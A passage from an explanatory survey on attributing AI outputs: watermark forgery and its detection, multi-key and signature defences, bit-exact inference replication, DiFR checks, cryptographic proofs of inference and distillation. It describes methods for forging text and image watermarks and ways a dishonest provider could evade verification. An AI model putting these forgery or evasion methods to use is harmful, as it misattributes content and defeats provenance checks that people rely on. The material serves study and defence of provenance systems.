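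Their tests on SynthID-Text used two attacking models, with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. The table gives the share of each model's texts that passed at a threshold meant for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attacker's model | Creative writing, 3B | Creative writing, 1B | Book reports, 3B | Book reports, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on marked text | 6% | 15% | 9% | 7% |
| Training only | 43% | 38% | 11% | 18% |
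| DITTO | 84% | 87% | 13% | 6% |

In the ETH Zurich test, SynthID-Text resisted a forger who counted words, but the creative writing results show that it did not reliably resist one who trained a model. On book reports, however, DITTO did hardly better than a model that had not been trained on watermarked text.

The first row also shows that models with no mark exceeded the threshold in 6–15% of cases instead of 1%, so some of the successes are false positives. Each figure comes from a small test set, and An and colleagues measured writing quality only by how predictable the text was to another model. The student and the watermarked model were both from the Llama family. When the attackers imitated green-list marks on models from other families, 43–55% of their texts passed.

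A model can inherit another model's watermark without anyone amplifying it or intending a forgery. If a company trains a chatbot on another company's watermarked answers, the chatbot's ordinary outputs may often pass the other company's check and be attributed to the wrong model. With green lists, training alone raised the pass rate to between 34% and 93%.

### Copying an image mark from one picture

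If a watermark adds nearly the same pattern to every image, a forger can recover the pattern by averaging many marked images. Averaging fails when the encoder adapts the pattern to each image.

Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, forged watermarks from a single marked image each. They trained a network to tell clean photographs from copies with artificial waves, lines and noise. The training data contained no real watermarks, but the network learned to recognize faint, unnatural patterns. It can estimate the pattern in a marked picture, and the forger can add that pattern to another picture. Training took 60 hours on eight graphics processors, and the same network works on different watermarks without retraining.

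The test measured how many bits of the hidden message the genuine decoder read correctly from the forged pictures. Guessing gives 50%.

| Watermark | Averaging 100 marked images | One marked image |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 91% | 83% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% |
| Video Seal | 59% | 83% |

The statistical significance of these percentages depends on the length of the message. MBRS carries 256 bits, so 83% is 212 correct bits, more than ten standard deviations above the 128 expected by chance. A detector that tests for a significant match would accept the forgery, but one that requires every bit to be correct would reject it. For a 100-bit message, 61% would be only about two standard deviations above chance.

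The forged patterns were also stronger than a careful provider would use. Their average PSNR was 31.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about seven brightness steps per pixel.

Souček and colleagues think TrustMark resisted the attack because both its encoder and its decoder depend on the image. Video Seal's encoder adapts the mark to the image, but its decoder mostly ignores the image and accepts a mark taken from another one. They recommend training decoders to reject marks that belong to a different image. The attack does not work on marks in the starting noise, such as Tree-Ring, though other methods can forge them. The test did not include Google's SynthID for images, so it does not show whether SynthID is secure.

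### Telling forged text from genuine text

Forgers who learn from a limited sample leave traces. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) builds on the fact that such a forger knows which words are green only after word sequences that were common in the collected answers, and has to guess after rare ones. The provider's software has every list, so it favours green words equally after common and rare sequences.

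The test assigns each token two numbers, x for its colour (1 for green and 0 for red) and y for how common its word sequence is in ordinary text, and computes the correlation S between them. If colour and frequency are independent, √T · S approximately follows a standard normal distribution for a text of T tokens, and its absolute value exceeds 2.58 only 1% of the time. If forgery causes a correlation of 0.08, the expected value of √T · S is 1.8 for 500 tokens and 4.4 for 3,000, so the test would miss most of the shorter forgeries and catch nearly all of the longer ones.

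Genuine text can also show some correlation. The model often has no choice within very common phrases, so the colours there are random even with the watermark on. The provider can correct for this by having the model continue the text's first 25 tokens and comparing the correlation in the continuation with that in the original.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested forgeries made with the 2024 stealing method and by models trained on watermarked text. They set their test so that it would wrongly flag at most 1% of genuine watermarked texts as forged.

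| Total length in tokens | Forgeries identified |
|---|---|
| 500 | 16–62% |
| 1,000 | 37–93% |
| 2,000 | 73–100% |
| 3,000 | 91–100% |

The ranges cover different watermark settings and forgers. A provider can combine several short texts if it knows they come from one source, but a single forged news item of 500 tokens may well go undetected. The ETH Zurich researchers later found that the test also worked on SynthID-Text watermarks forged with the stealing attack.

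The test assumes that the key has not leaked, because a forger with the key leaves no such trace. Gloaguen and colleagues prove nothing about its detection rate, and they expect that forgers who choose their queries adaptively could avoid the pattern. The test would probably also miss small edits to a genuine answer, since the provider's own software chose nearly all the words. Only someone with the key can run the test. This is usually the provider, which has an interest in finding forgery when its chatbot is accused of writing something harmful.

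### Using several keys

Aremu and colleagues try to stop forgers from learning a usable pattern. The provider keeps r keys and picks one at random for each answer. The detector tests for all of them and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. A forger who learns from answers made with different keys tends to reproduce several patterns at once, so the detector rejects the forgery.

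If a forged text triggers each of the r detectors independently with probability a, the chance that exactly one of them reports a match is

r · a · (1 − a)^(r − 1)

With four keys and a = 0.8, this is only 2.6%. But a weaker forgery does better. The chance is highest at a = 1/r, where it equals

(1 − 1/r)^(r − 1)

That bound is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it never falls below about 37% however many keys the provider uses. Aremu and colleagues describe a limit of 1/r, which would be 25% for four keys, but their theorem gives only this weaker bound. In their experiments, the defence reduced forgery of an image watermark to as little as 2% against an attack that averaged marked images.

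The defence depends on the forger not knowing which key marked which answer. If a provider gave each account its own key, for example, a forger could collect answers from one account and learn that key's pattern. Testing more keys also takes more computation and requires a stricter threshold for each test. With four keys, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% means limiting each test's rate to about 0.25%, so the detector misses more genuine marks.

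Pang and colleagues found that using more keys also makes the watermark easier to remove. An attacker who asks for the same text repeatedly gets answers that favour different words, and combining them cancels much of the pattern. Using several keys also doesn't protect against an inserted "not", because the edited text still matches exactly one key.

### Signatures that tolerate edits

Digital signatures, which also protect C2PA metadata, offer much stronger guarantees against forgery. Some earlier watermarks hide a signature of one passage in the wording of the next. These watermarks resist forgery, but an ordinary signature fails if a single bit of the signed passage changes, so they don't survive edits to that passage.

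Lin and colleagues replace it with a robust signature, which accepts any message close to one the provider signed and rejects messages far from every signed message. They build the signature mainly from a property-preserving hash, a short digest that lets a verifier tell whether two messages are close.

A simplified digest for bit strings shows how this is possible. The string 0110001 has ones at positions 2, 3 and 7. The exclusive-or operation (XOR) compares the binary digits of two numbers and keeps a 1 wherever they differ. Applying it to 2, 3 and 7 in turn gives 6. If somebody changes the fifth bit, the ones are at positions 2, 3, 5 and 7, which combine to 3. The XOR of 6 and 3 is 5, the position of the change.

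A verifier that relied on this digest alone would be easy to fool, because many very different strings also combine to 6. The provider therefore adds an ordinary cryptographic hash of the original. The verifier flips the fifth bit back and checks whether the result's hash matches it. Practical digests use error-correcting codes to locate many changes instead of one.

To sign a message y, the provider computes its digest h(y) and an ordinary signature τ of that digest. The robust signature is the pair (h(y), τ). Given a possibly edited message ζ, a verifier checks that τ is valid for h(y) and uses the digest to check that ζ is close to y. A forger would have to either sign a new digest, which would break the ordinary signature scheme, or find a message that is far from a signed message but still passes the closeness check against its digest, which would break the hash.

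The watermark then links passages of text together:

1. The model writes a first block of text normally.
2. The provider's software computes the robust signature of that block.
3. The software hides the signature in the random choices behind the next block, in a way that survives some changes.
4. It signs the second block, hides that signature in the third, and so on.

The verifier extracts the signature from each block and checks it against the preceding block. Since the digest reveals which bits have changed, the verifier can also reconstruct the original wording without the prompt or a stored copy, which Lin and colleagues call recoverability.

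Recoverability helps readers deal with small edits that reverse the meaning. If someone changes "the drug is safe" to "the drug is toxic", the altered text still passes and doesn't count as a forgery under the game's definition. But the verifier can show that the model wrote "safe", so a reader can judge who is responsible for the claim. Similarly, a teacher could compare a student's essay with the passages a chatbot wrote.

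One version of the scheme has a public detection key, so a provider could let anyone check texts without helping them forge the watermark. This version tolerates changes to a smaller share of the text as the blocks get longer, while the version with a secret detection key tolerates changes to a constant share. Both need high-entropy text to hide the signatures robustly, but the protection against forgery does not depend on entropy.

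The guarantee does not cover the last block of a passage. Each block contains the signature of the one before it, so the last block is unsigned. The theorem ensures only that all the earlier blocks in an accepted passage are close to consecutive blocks of a real answer.

A larger limitation is that the guarantee covers only substitutions, which Lin and colleagues count in bits. Inserting a word misaligns the rest of its block with the signature. The verifier can look for an intact stretch elsewhere in the text, but there will be none if an editor has added a word to every block. Lin and colleagues expect that a similar construction could handle insertions and deletions but leave that to future work.

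Paraphrase is harder still to handle, because the scheme treats a thorough paraphrase as a distant text and the verifier cannot recover the mark. Covering paraphrases would require a digest that measures similarity of meaning and that no attacker can fool. Lin and colleagues cite researchers who tried something similar for images by signing a neural network's numerical description of each picture. Those researchers found that they could easily construct pictures that looked different but had nearly the same description, so a signature for one would also be valid for the other.

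## Reproducing outputs exactly with the model in hand

Re-running a model on the same prompt can test whether it produced a disputed output, even if the output has no watermark. What a match or mismatch proves depends on how closely a second run can reproduce the first.

Replication can mean three things:

- *Bitwise replication* reproduces every number in the model's computation exactly, down to the last binary digit.
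- *Statistical replication* produces outputs with the same probabilities as the original model.
- *Behavioural replication* produces outputs of similar content and quality, with different probabilities.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Eigen Labs, reports a case of bitwise replication. The team ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two servers with NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. In all 10,000 runs, the logits and tokens for a given prompt matched to the last bit. When they compared the H100 with the older A100, the logits differed by about 10⁻⁷ and no runs matched. The A100 is still a statistical replica for any practical purpose, because a difference that small changes a token's probability by less than one in ten million.

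*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted several open models to whole-number arithmetic. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But conversion changed the next-token probabilities. A converted Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions.

### Addition that depends on its order

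The same weights, prompt and random seed can give different text because computers round. In the usual 32-bit format, a number has 24 significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. This is called floating-point arithmetic. Near 10⁸, 24 digits are enough only for multiples of 8, so

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

In the second line, the expression in brackets should equal −99,999,999. The format cannot represent this number, so the computer rounds it to −10⁸ and the 1 is lost. The computer is working correctly in both calculations.

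A model's logits come from a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms, and a GPU can add those terms in different orders. For example, one core that adds 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1 from left to right gets 1. If one core adds the first two numbers, another adds the last two, and their results are then combined, the total is 0, although the exact answer is 2.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can determine how the software computes each sum. A large batch contains enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores. The software switches between these methods by choosing a different kernel, which is a GPU program for a single operation such as multiplying two matrices. Another user's request that arrives at the same time can therefore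 change the rounding in someone's answer.

The choice of kernel also depends on the software version, and the chip itself fixes part of the order of addition. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how NVIDIA's matrix-multiplying circuits add up sixteen products of 16-bit numbers. The A100 adds the first eight products to the running total, then the other eight. The H100 adds all sixteen at once. If the first two products are 10⁸ and −10⁸, the ninth is 1, and everything else is 0, the A100 cancels the large numbers first and returns 1. The H100 aligns every number with the largest one, which cuts off the 1, and returns 0.

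### How one near-tie changes a whole text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is usually well ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment with the open model Qwen3-235B at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit. The lab asked the model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses shared the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

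After that, the texts could diverge, because the model computes each new token from all the tokens before it. A different token at position 103 changes the logits at position 104 far more than rounding does.

At a temperature of 1, a small shift Δ in one token's logit changes its probability p by about

p · (1 − p) · Δ

If Δ is 0.01, a probability of 50% changes by about 0.25 percentage points, and a probability of 99% changes by only about 0.01 percentage points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, run on three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variation was similar in size across all the models and chips.

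Even with a fixed random seed, rounding differences can change which token the software samples. In the three-token example at the beginning, the software picks the top token if the random number is below 0.665. If rounding moves that boundary to 0.6651, a random number of 0.66505 now selects the top token, which it did not before.

### Fixing the order

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the variation comes from changes in the server's load, which change the batch size. Many engineers blamed GPU cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order. That order can change the result of atomic additions, where each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But a language model typically generates text without any atomic additions, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical bits each time. A server that received exactly the same set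 of requests again would produce the same answers, but a user can't see or control the other users' requests.

To fix this, the lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case was attention, the operation in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. If a sum runs over 1,000 earlier positions, ordinary software may divide it evenly among however many cores are free, for example four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256, so the same sum is split into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

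Batch invariance made the model slower. A server running the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that builds on this work. Another serving program, vLLM, also has a deterministic mode.

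Making one user's output reproducible can slow down requests from users who don't need reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a batch of eleven requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids special kernels by padding batches to controlled shapes, so that the fast kernels always add in the same order. It produced 15–324% more output than batch-invariant software, and did best when many requests needed determinism.

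Other things vary on a server besides batch size. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always get bitwise-identical logits at every position, however the server schedules the work. The paper tests existing programs against this definition by changing the batch size, reading the prompt in pieces, reading a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, and reusing stored results from an earlier request. The table shows how many comparisons matched exactly for the small open model Gemma 3 4B on an H200 chip. The two deterministic modes used the same attention software as the default.

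| Program | Batch size | Prompt in pieces | One pass or token by token | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the same two deterministic modes produced matching outputs in every comparison, so a test on one model is weak evidence about another. Vosti fixes every kernel in advance, and Qin and colleagues proved with software tools that scheduling and storage cannot change its logits, assuming the compiler and a few other components work correctly. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

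The third column of results matters most for provenance. Running the model over a finished text in one pass is several times faster than generating the text again, so a verifier would prefer to do that. But if the single pass changes the logits, as it did in most tests of the existing programs, the verifier has to repeat the original token-by-token process to get an exact match.

### Recording the conditions instead

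In June 2026, Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that a provider can keep its fast kernels and still give a verifier exact results. The provider only has to record the conditions under which the model ran:

1. the chip model
2. the exact weights, in the number format in which the provider ran them
3. how the provider divided the model among several chips
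4. the versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every step

The first four rarely change while a server is running, and the fifth adds one whole number per step. If the server reads some prompts while it writes answers to others, the provider also has to record each request's stage and length. To reproduce the text as well as the logits, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and random numbers.

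When these conditions matched, repeated runs of unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software produced bit-for-bit identical results, including in some tests with about 120,000 tokens of context. Different chips of the same model also produced identical results. The number of other requests in a batch could change the results, but their contents never did.

Cankaya found one source of true nondeterminism, atomic additions in certain kernels for models that store their weights as small integers. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave different results from run to run with such a kernel and identical results with another. Only Kimi K2 Thinking remained nondeterministic in these tests, also because of atomic additions. Thinking Machines Lab's claim that text generation needs no atomic additions therefore holds for most models but not all.

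Once the conditions are on record, a verifier can use rounding errors to check them. If a provider claims to have run a batch of four but ran a batch of eight, the last digits will often differ from those a batch of four would produce. This works only if the verifier can reproduce the chip's arithmetic. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, a wrong batch size changed the numbers about as much as switching chips did, so nobody could have detected the wrong batch size.

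### Predicting a GPU's results without the GPU

A verifier may not have the right chip, particularly years later. Badash and colleagues therefore built a program that reproduces GPU matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details of its arithmetic, so they inferred the missing ones from chosen inputs. In one test, two products, 1 and −1, cancel, and a third product gets smaller with each attempt. The size at which the third product vanishes from the result shows how many digits the chip keeps. Other tests showed that the chip cuts off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

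The program matched the GPUs exactly on 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. It covers three chip generations and three number formats, but only matrix multiplication, not a whole language model.

Cankaya's emulator also covers the rest of the calculation, including attention, the order in which the software adds numbers, and the approximations that GPUs use for exponentials and square roots. To emulate these approximations, Cankaya ran the GPU on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results, which take up 4 gigabytes for the exponential function alone. The main test model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers.

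The emulator predicted every intermediate value correctly in these tests:

- the feed-forward part of a layer on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S, when the GPU used NVIDIA's open CUTLASS kernels
- the attention part of a layer on the A100, for a 4,000-token input
- the whole model on the A100

Standard software uses NVIDIA's proprietary cuBLAS kernels, which may add numbers in a different order. After Cankaya catalogued which kernel cuBLAS selects for each matrix size, the emulator also matched on the A100 and L40S. On the H100, it matched for inputs of 250 tokens or more. At 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one step were wrong because cuBLAS had switched to a family of kernels whose order of addition is unknown. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, but Cankaya inspected the code of one and found no operation that the emulator lacks.

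Emulation is slow. The program from Badash and colleagues took about 48 seconds on a laptop chip to emulate an H100 multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, a rate of roughly 2.9 billion operations per second. At that speed, the multiplications for a 300-token prompt and answer from an 8-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour. That is fast enough to check one disputed text but too slow to check all of a provider's traffic.

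An auditor can check a random sample instead. If a provider falsifies a share p of its records and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is 96%. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 typical requests to a large model would occupy about three server processors for a day, or at least ten times as many with the emulation overhead. The laptop program would need about 43 years for the same work, so the estimate depends on much faster code than Badash and colleagues have published.

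### What an exact match proves

If the verifier knows all the conditions, the check is simple. In the system that Alves and colleagues describe, every request fixes the software, the chip type, the sampling settings and the random seed. The operator signs a hash of the request and a hash of the output. Anyone who disputes the result can have others run the request again and compare the bytes. A single differing byte counts against the operator. During testing, Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches to faulty memory, so they now require operators to switch on error correction.

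A match is strong evidence that this model produced exactly this output from this input. A different model would have to make the same choice at every position, which is very unlikely in a long text with many plausible wordings. A match on a short or predictable answer is weaker evidence, because many models would give the same answer, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

The verifier also needs to know that nobody chose the seed to fit the text. If a model would write a certain one-sentence answer once in a million attempts, someone who wants to attribute that sentence to the model can find a seed that produces it by trying about a million. For a 200-token text in which each token is an even choice between two options, the search would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts. Solberg's system prevents such searches by deriving the seed from a number that the client supplies.

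The prompt needs the same scrutiny, because almost any chatbot will reproduce a given paragraph exactly if the prompt contains that paragraph and asks the chatbot to repeat it. A re-run shows that the model gives this answer to this prompt, but only a signed record can show that the provider's server did so on a particular day.

### Comparing runs when the conditions are unknown

Often the verifier has the weights but doesn't know the batch size or the chip, so an exact comparison would reject many honest outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding.

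Their main method, Token-DiFR, requires the random seed. It relies on the fact that vLLM and many similar programs sample with the Gumbel-max trick, the same one that Aaronson's watermark uses. The software adds a random number gᵢ to the logit ℓᵢ of each token, scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The seed determines every gᵢ. The verifier reads the disputed text in one pass, computes the totals at each position, and finds the token that should have been sampled. The score for that position is that token's total minus the total of the token in the text. The score is capped so that rare outliers don't dominate the average.

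Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.3 for "large", 2.2 for "big" and −1.5 for "tiny". The score is 0 if the text has "large" and 0.1 if it has "big", a difference that might be due to rounding. If the text has "tiny", the score is 3.8, which would be hard to explain by rounding. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from runs known to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on about a million tokens per configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. They then looked for providers that had lowered quality to save money, for example by storing each weight in only 4 bits.

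| What the provider changed | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | about 300 in the best case |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Less precise storage of earlier tokens' data | 1,000–5,000 |

These figures are for the two models with 8 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, the separation was almost perfect (an AUC above 0.999 at a false-positive rate of 1%). The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder to check because honest runs on different chips varied more. The standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when both sides used the same chips and software, but not when the verifier had to allow for several chip types.

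The wrong-seed experiment is the closest to a provenance check. Its texts came from the right model with the right settings, but with a different seed from the one the provider claimed, and a few hundred tokens were enough to detect the mismatch. Text by a person or an unrelated model should be even easier to reject, since the claimed model would also give many of its tokens low logits.

A variant called Activation-DiFR compares the model's internal values. The provider stores a compressed version of these values while the model writes, and the verifier recomputes them. The method detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens and doesn't need the seed. It is weak evidence of who wrote the text, because anyone with the model can feed it a human-written essay and record valid internal values. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a record shows only that the model processed the text, not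 that the model generated it.

Without a seed or internal values, the verifier can still measure how probable the text is under the model, but needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some changes. A dishonest provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until a cheaper model's average score looks right. Customers can already test companies that host open models by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the need for a seed. But a company could recognise such requests and run the proper model only for them.

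### Proofs for verifiers without the weights

Neither method helps an outsider check a closed model, because both require the weights. A cryptographic proof of inference removes that requirement. The provider publishes a commitment, a short digest that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider then sends each output with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the prompt. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

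Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. To check a claim that the product of two large matrices A and B is C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A · (B · r) = C · r

This replaces the multiplication of two matrices with three multiplications of a matrix by a list, which take much less computation. A wrong C would almost certainly fail, because the provider could not predict r. Proof systems apply the same idea to every step of the model, without requiring the verifier to see the matrices.

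These proofs give a much stronger guarantee than a statistical comparison does. For Solberg's system, the chance that a false proof passes is at most about 2⁻¹⁰³, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Generating proofs used to be prohibitively slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system called ZKTorch that needed 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference with the same model using another system, zkLLM. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on an ordinary processor.

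Newer systems are far faster. Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system that Anthropic developed at about the same time.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

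Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which partly explains the speed. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as running the converted model. A verifier can check the proof in 19 seconds on a single processor core.

The systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the point at which the model stopped, and the random draws. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, and it doesn't check random sampling. If someone cuts off the end of a reply, FlashProve accepts the rest as a shorter reply. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits open models.

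*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a compromise that requires less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. The verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds. The proof covers only the part of the calculation on that path, so the verifier can miss a false value elsewhere.

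Sable and FlashProve both require whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a calculation with one exact answer. The proof therefore applies to a converted model, not the original. On encyclopaedia text, the most likely token under FlashProve's converted model differed from the original's at 7–9% of positions. A provider that wants to offer such proofs has to serve the converted model from the start, because it cannot later prove that the original model wrote a disputed answer.

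### Why an edited output no longer matches

All these checks need the model's weights, the output as the model produced it, and the full input, including any hidden instructions the provider put before the user's prompt. With a cryptographic proof, only the provider has to hold the weights.

An exact comparison fails after any edit. Removing one comma changes the hash of a text, and saving a picture as a JPEG changes most of its pixels slightly. A cryptographic proof applies to one sequence of tokens, so it doesn't cover a version with a different word. When a comparison fails, the verifier can't tell whether the model never wrote the text or somebody corrected a spelling mistake in it.

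Token-DiFR might survive a few edits, though Karvonen and colleagues did not test this. If someone replaces one word, that word will probably get a high score. The model would compute the next totals from slightly different text but with the same random numbers, so most of the original tokens might still have the highest totals. Inserting a word does more damage, because it shifts every later token to a position with the wrong random numbers. The verifier would have to find the insertion and realign the text, which would be impossible after a paraphrase.

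If the provider has kept the original output, a verifier can search the stored outputs for the one that an edited text most resembles, using a method like the one Krishna and colleagues tested. The verifier can then re-run the model on the stored prompt to test whether that record is genuine. The verifier must still judge from the similarity of the two texts whether the edited one came from that record.

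## Copying a closed model closely enough to forge its signature

Re-running a model requires its weights, which the provider of a closed model keeps private. An outsider can only send prompts and study what the provider's programming interface (API) returns, usually text and occasionally some log-probabilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals for copying a model. A high-accuracy copy does as well as the original on some task, while a high-fidelity copy gives nearly the same output for every input. Accuracy is enough for someone who only wants good essays, but a forger may need fidelity to pass a strict provenance check.

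### Distillation copies behaviour

In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to make those answers more probable. The training data contains the words the teacher produced but not the probabilities of the alternatives. In practice, the student reproduces the teacher's behaviour and may also pick up its watermark.

Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, tested how easily a classifier can tell a student from its teacher. The test is a game in which a hidden coin flip decides whether the teacher or the student answers a limited number of prompts, and a distinguisher guesses which of them it was. The distinguisher's advantage is

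| Pr[the guess is right] − ½ |

so 0 means that it does no better than chance. Both teachers were open models with 3 billion parameters. The students, with 0.5 billion (Qwen) and 1 billion (Llama), trained on 4,000 of their teacher's answers. DistilBERT and RoBERTa are small text models that Hasan trained as distinguishers and tested on 1,000 other prompts.

| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
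|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to the teacher's answers | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Accuracy of DistilBERT | 77.8% | 59.8% | 64.9% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% | 65.7% | 49.9% |

After distillation, RoBERTa could not distinguish the Llama student from its teacher, but DistilBERT still could, slightly. A failure to tell them apart therefore depends as much on the distinguisher as on the copy. An accuracy of 54.5% is nearly useless for judging a single answer, but if the errors are independent, a majority verdict over 1,001 answers from the same model would be right about 99.8% of the time.

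*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The researchers collected its answers to 200,000 prompts and trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell those answers from the student's. The student then learned to write answers that the discriminator scored highly, while the discriminator kept adapting. An automatic grader gave a student with 14 billion parameters an average score of 52.1, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat.

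This result cannot show that the student became nearly identical to GPT-5-Chat, because the student had already scored 50.0, within 1.7 points of GPT-5-Chat, before any distillation. Ordinary distillation also made the student share more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the new method did, but led to a lower score. Chi and colleagues illustrated why with a toy teacher whose ten possible outputs formed several peaks of probability. Their method concentrated the student on the peaks it could reach, so the student gave good answers without reproducing the teacher's full range.

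Companies allegedly do this on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 80 times as many answers as Chi and colleagues used. In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. These allegations concern how much data the companies took and which abilities they wanted, and are not evidence that any resulting model has the same word probabilities as Claude.

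### Telling two models apart from samples

A test of model equality asks whether two collections of answers could have come from the same probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for customers who suspect that a company is not running the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts to the company and to a trusted copy of the model, then computes

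distance = A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2 · A(P, Q)

where P and Q are the two collections. A is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose that two trusted answers agree at 12 positions on average, two of the company's answers at 14, and one of each at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. If both collections came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0.

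To judge whether 8 is unusually large, the customer can pool all the answers, split them at random into two collections, recompute the distance, and repeat this many times. If hardly any random split gives a distance of 8 or more, the models probably differ.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, and a false-positive rate of 5%. Across various changes to five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected the typical change about three times in four. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which barely affects the output. It nearly always distinguished outputs from different models, except for pairs within the Llama family, which it told apart about 75% of the time. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on computer code for just 42 steps, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia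 articles more than half the time.

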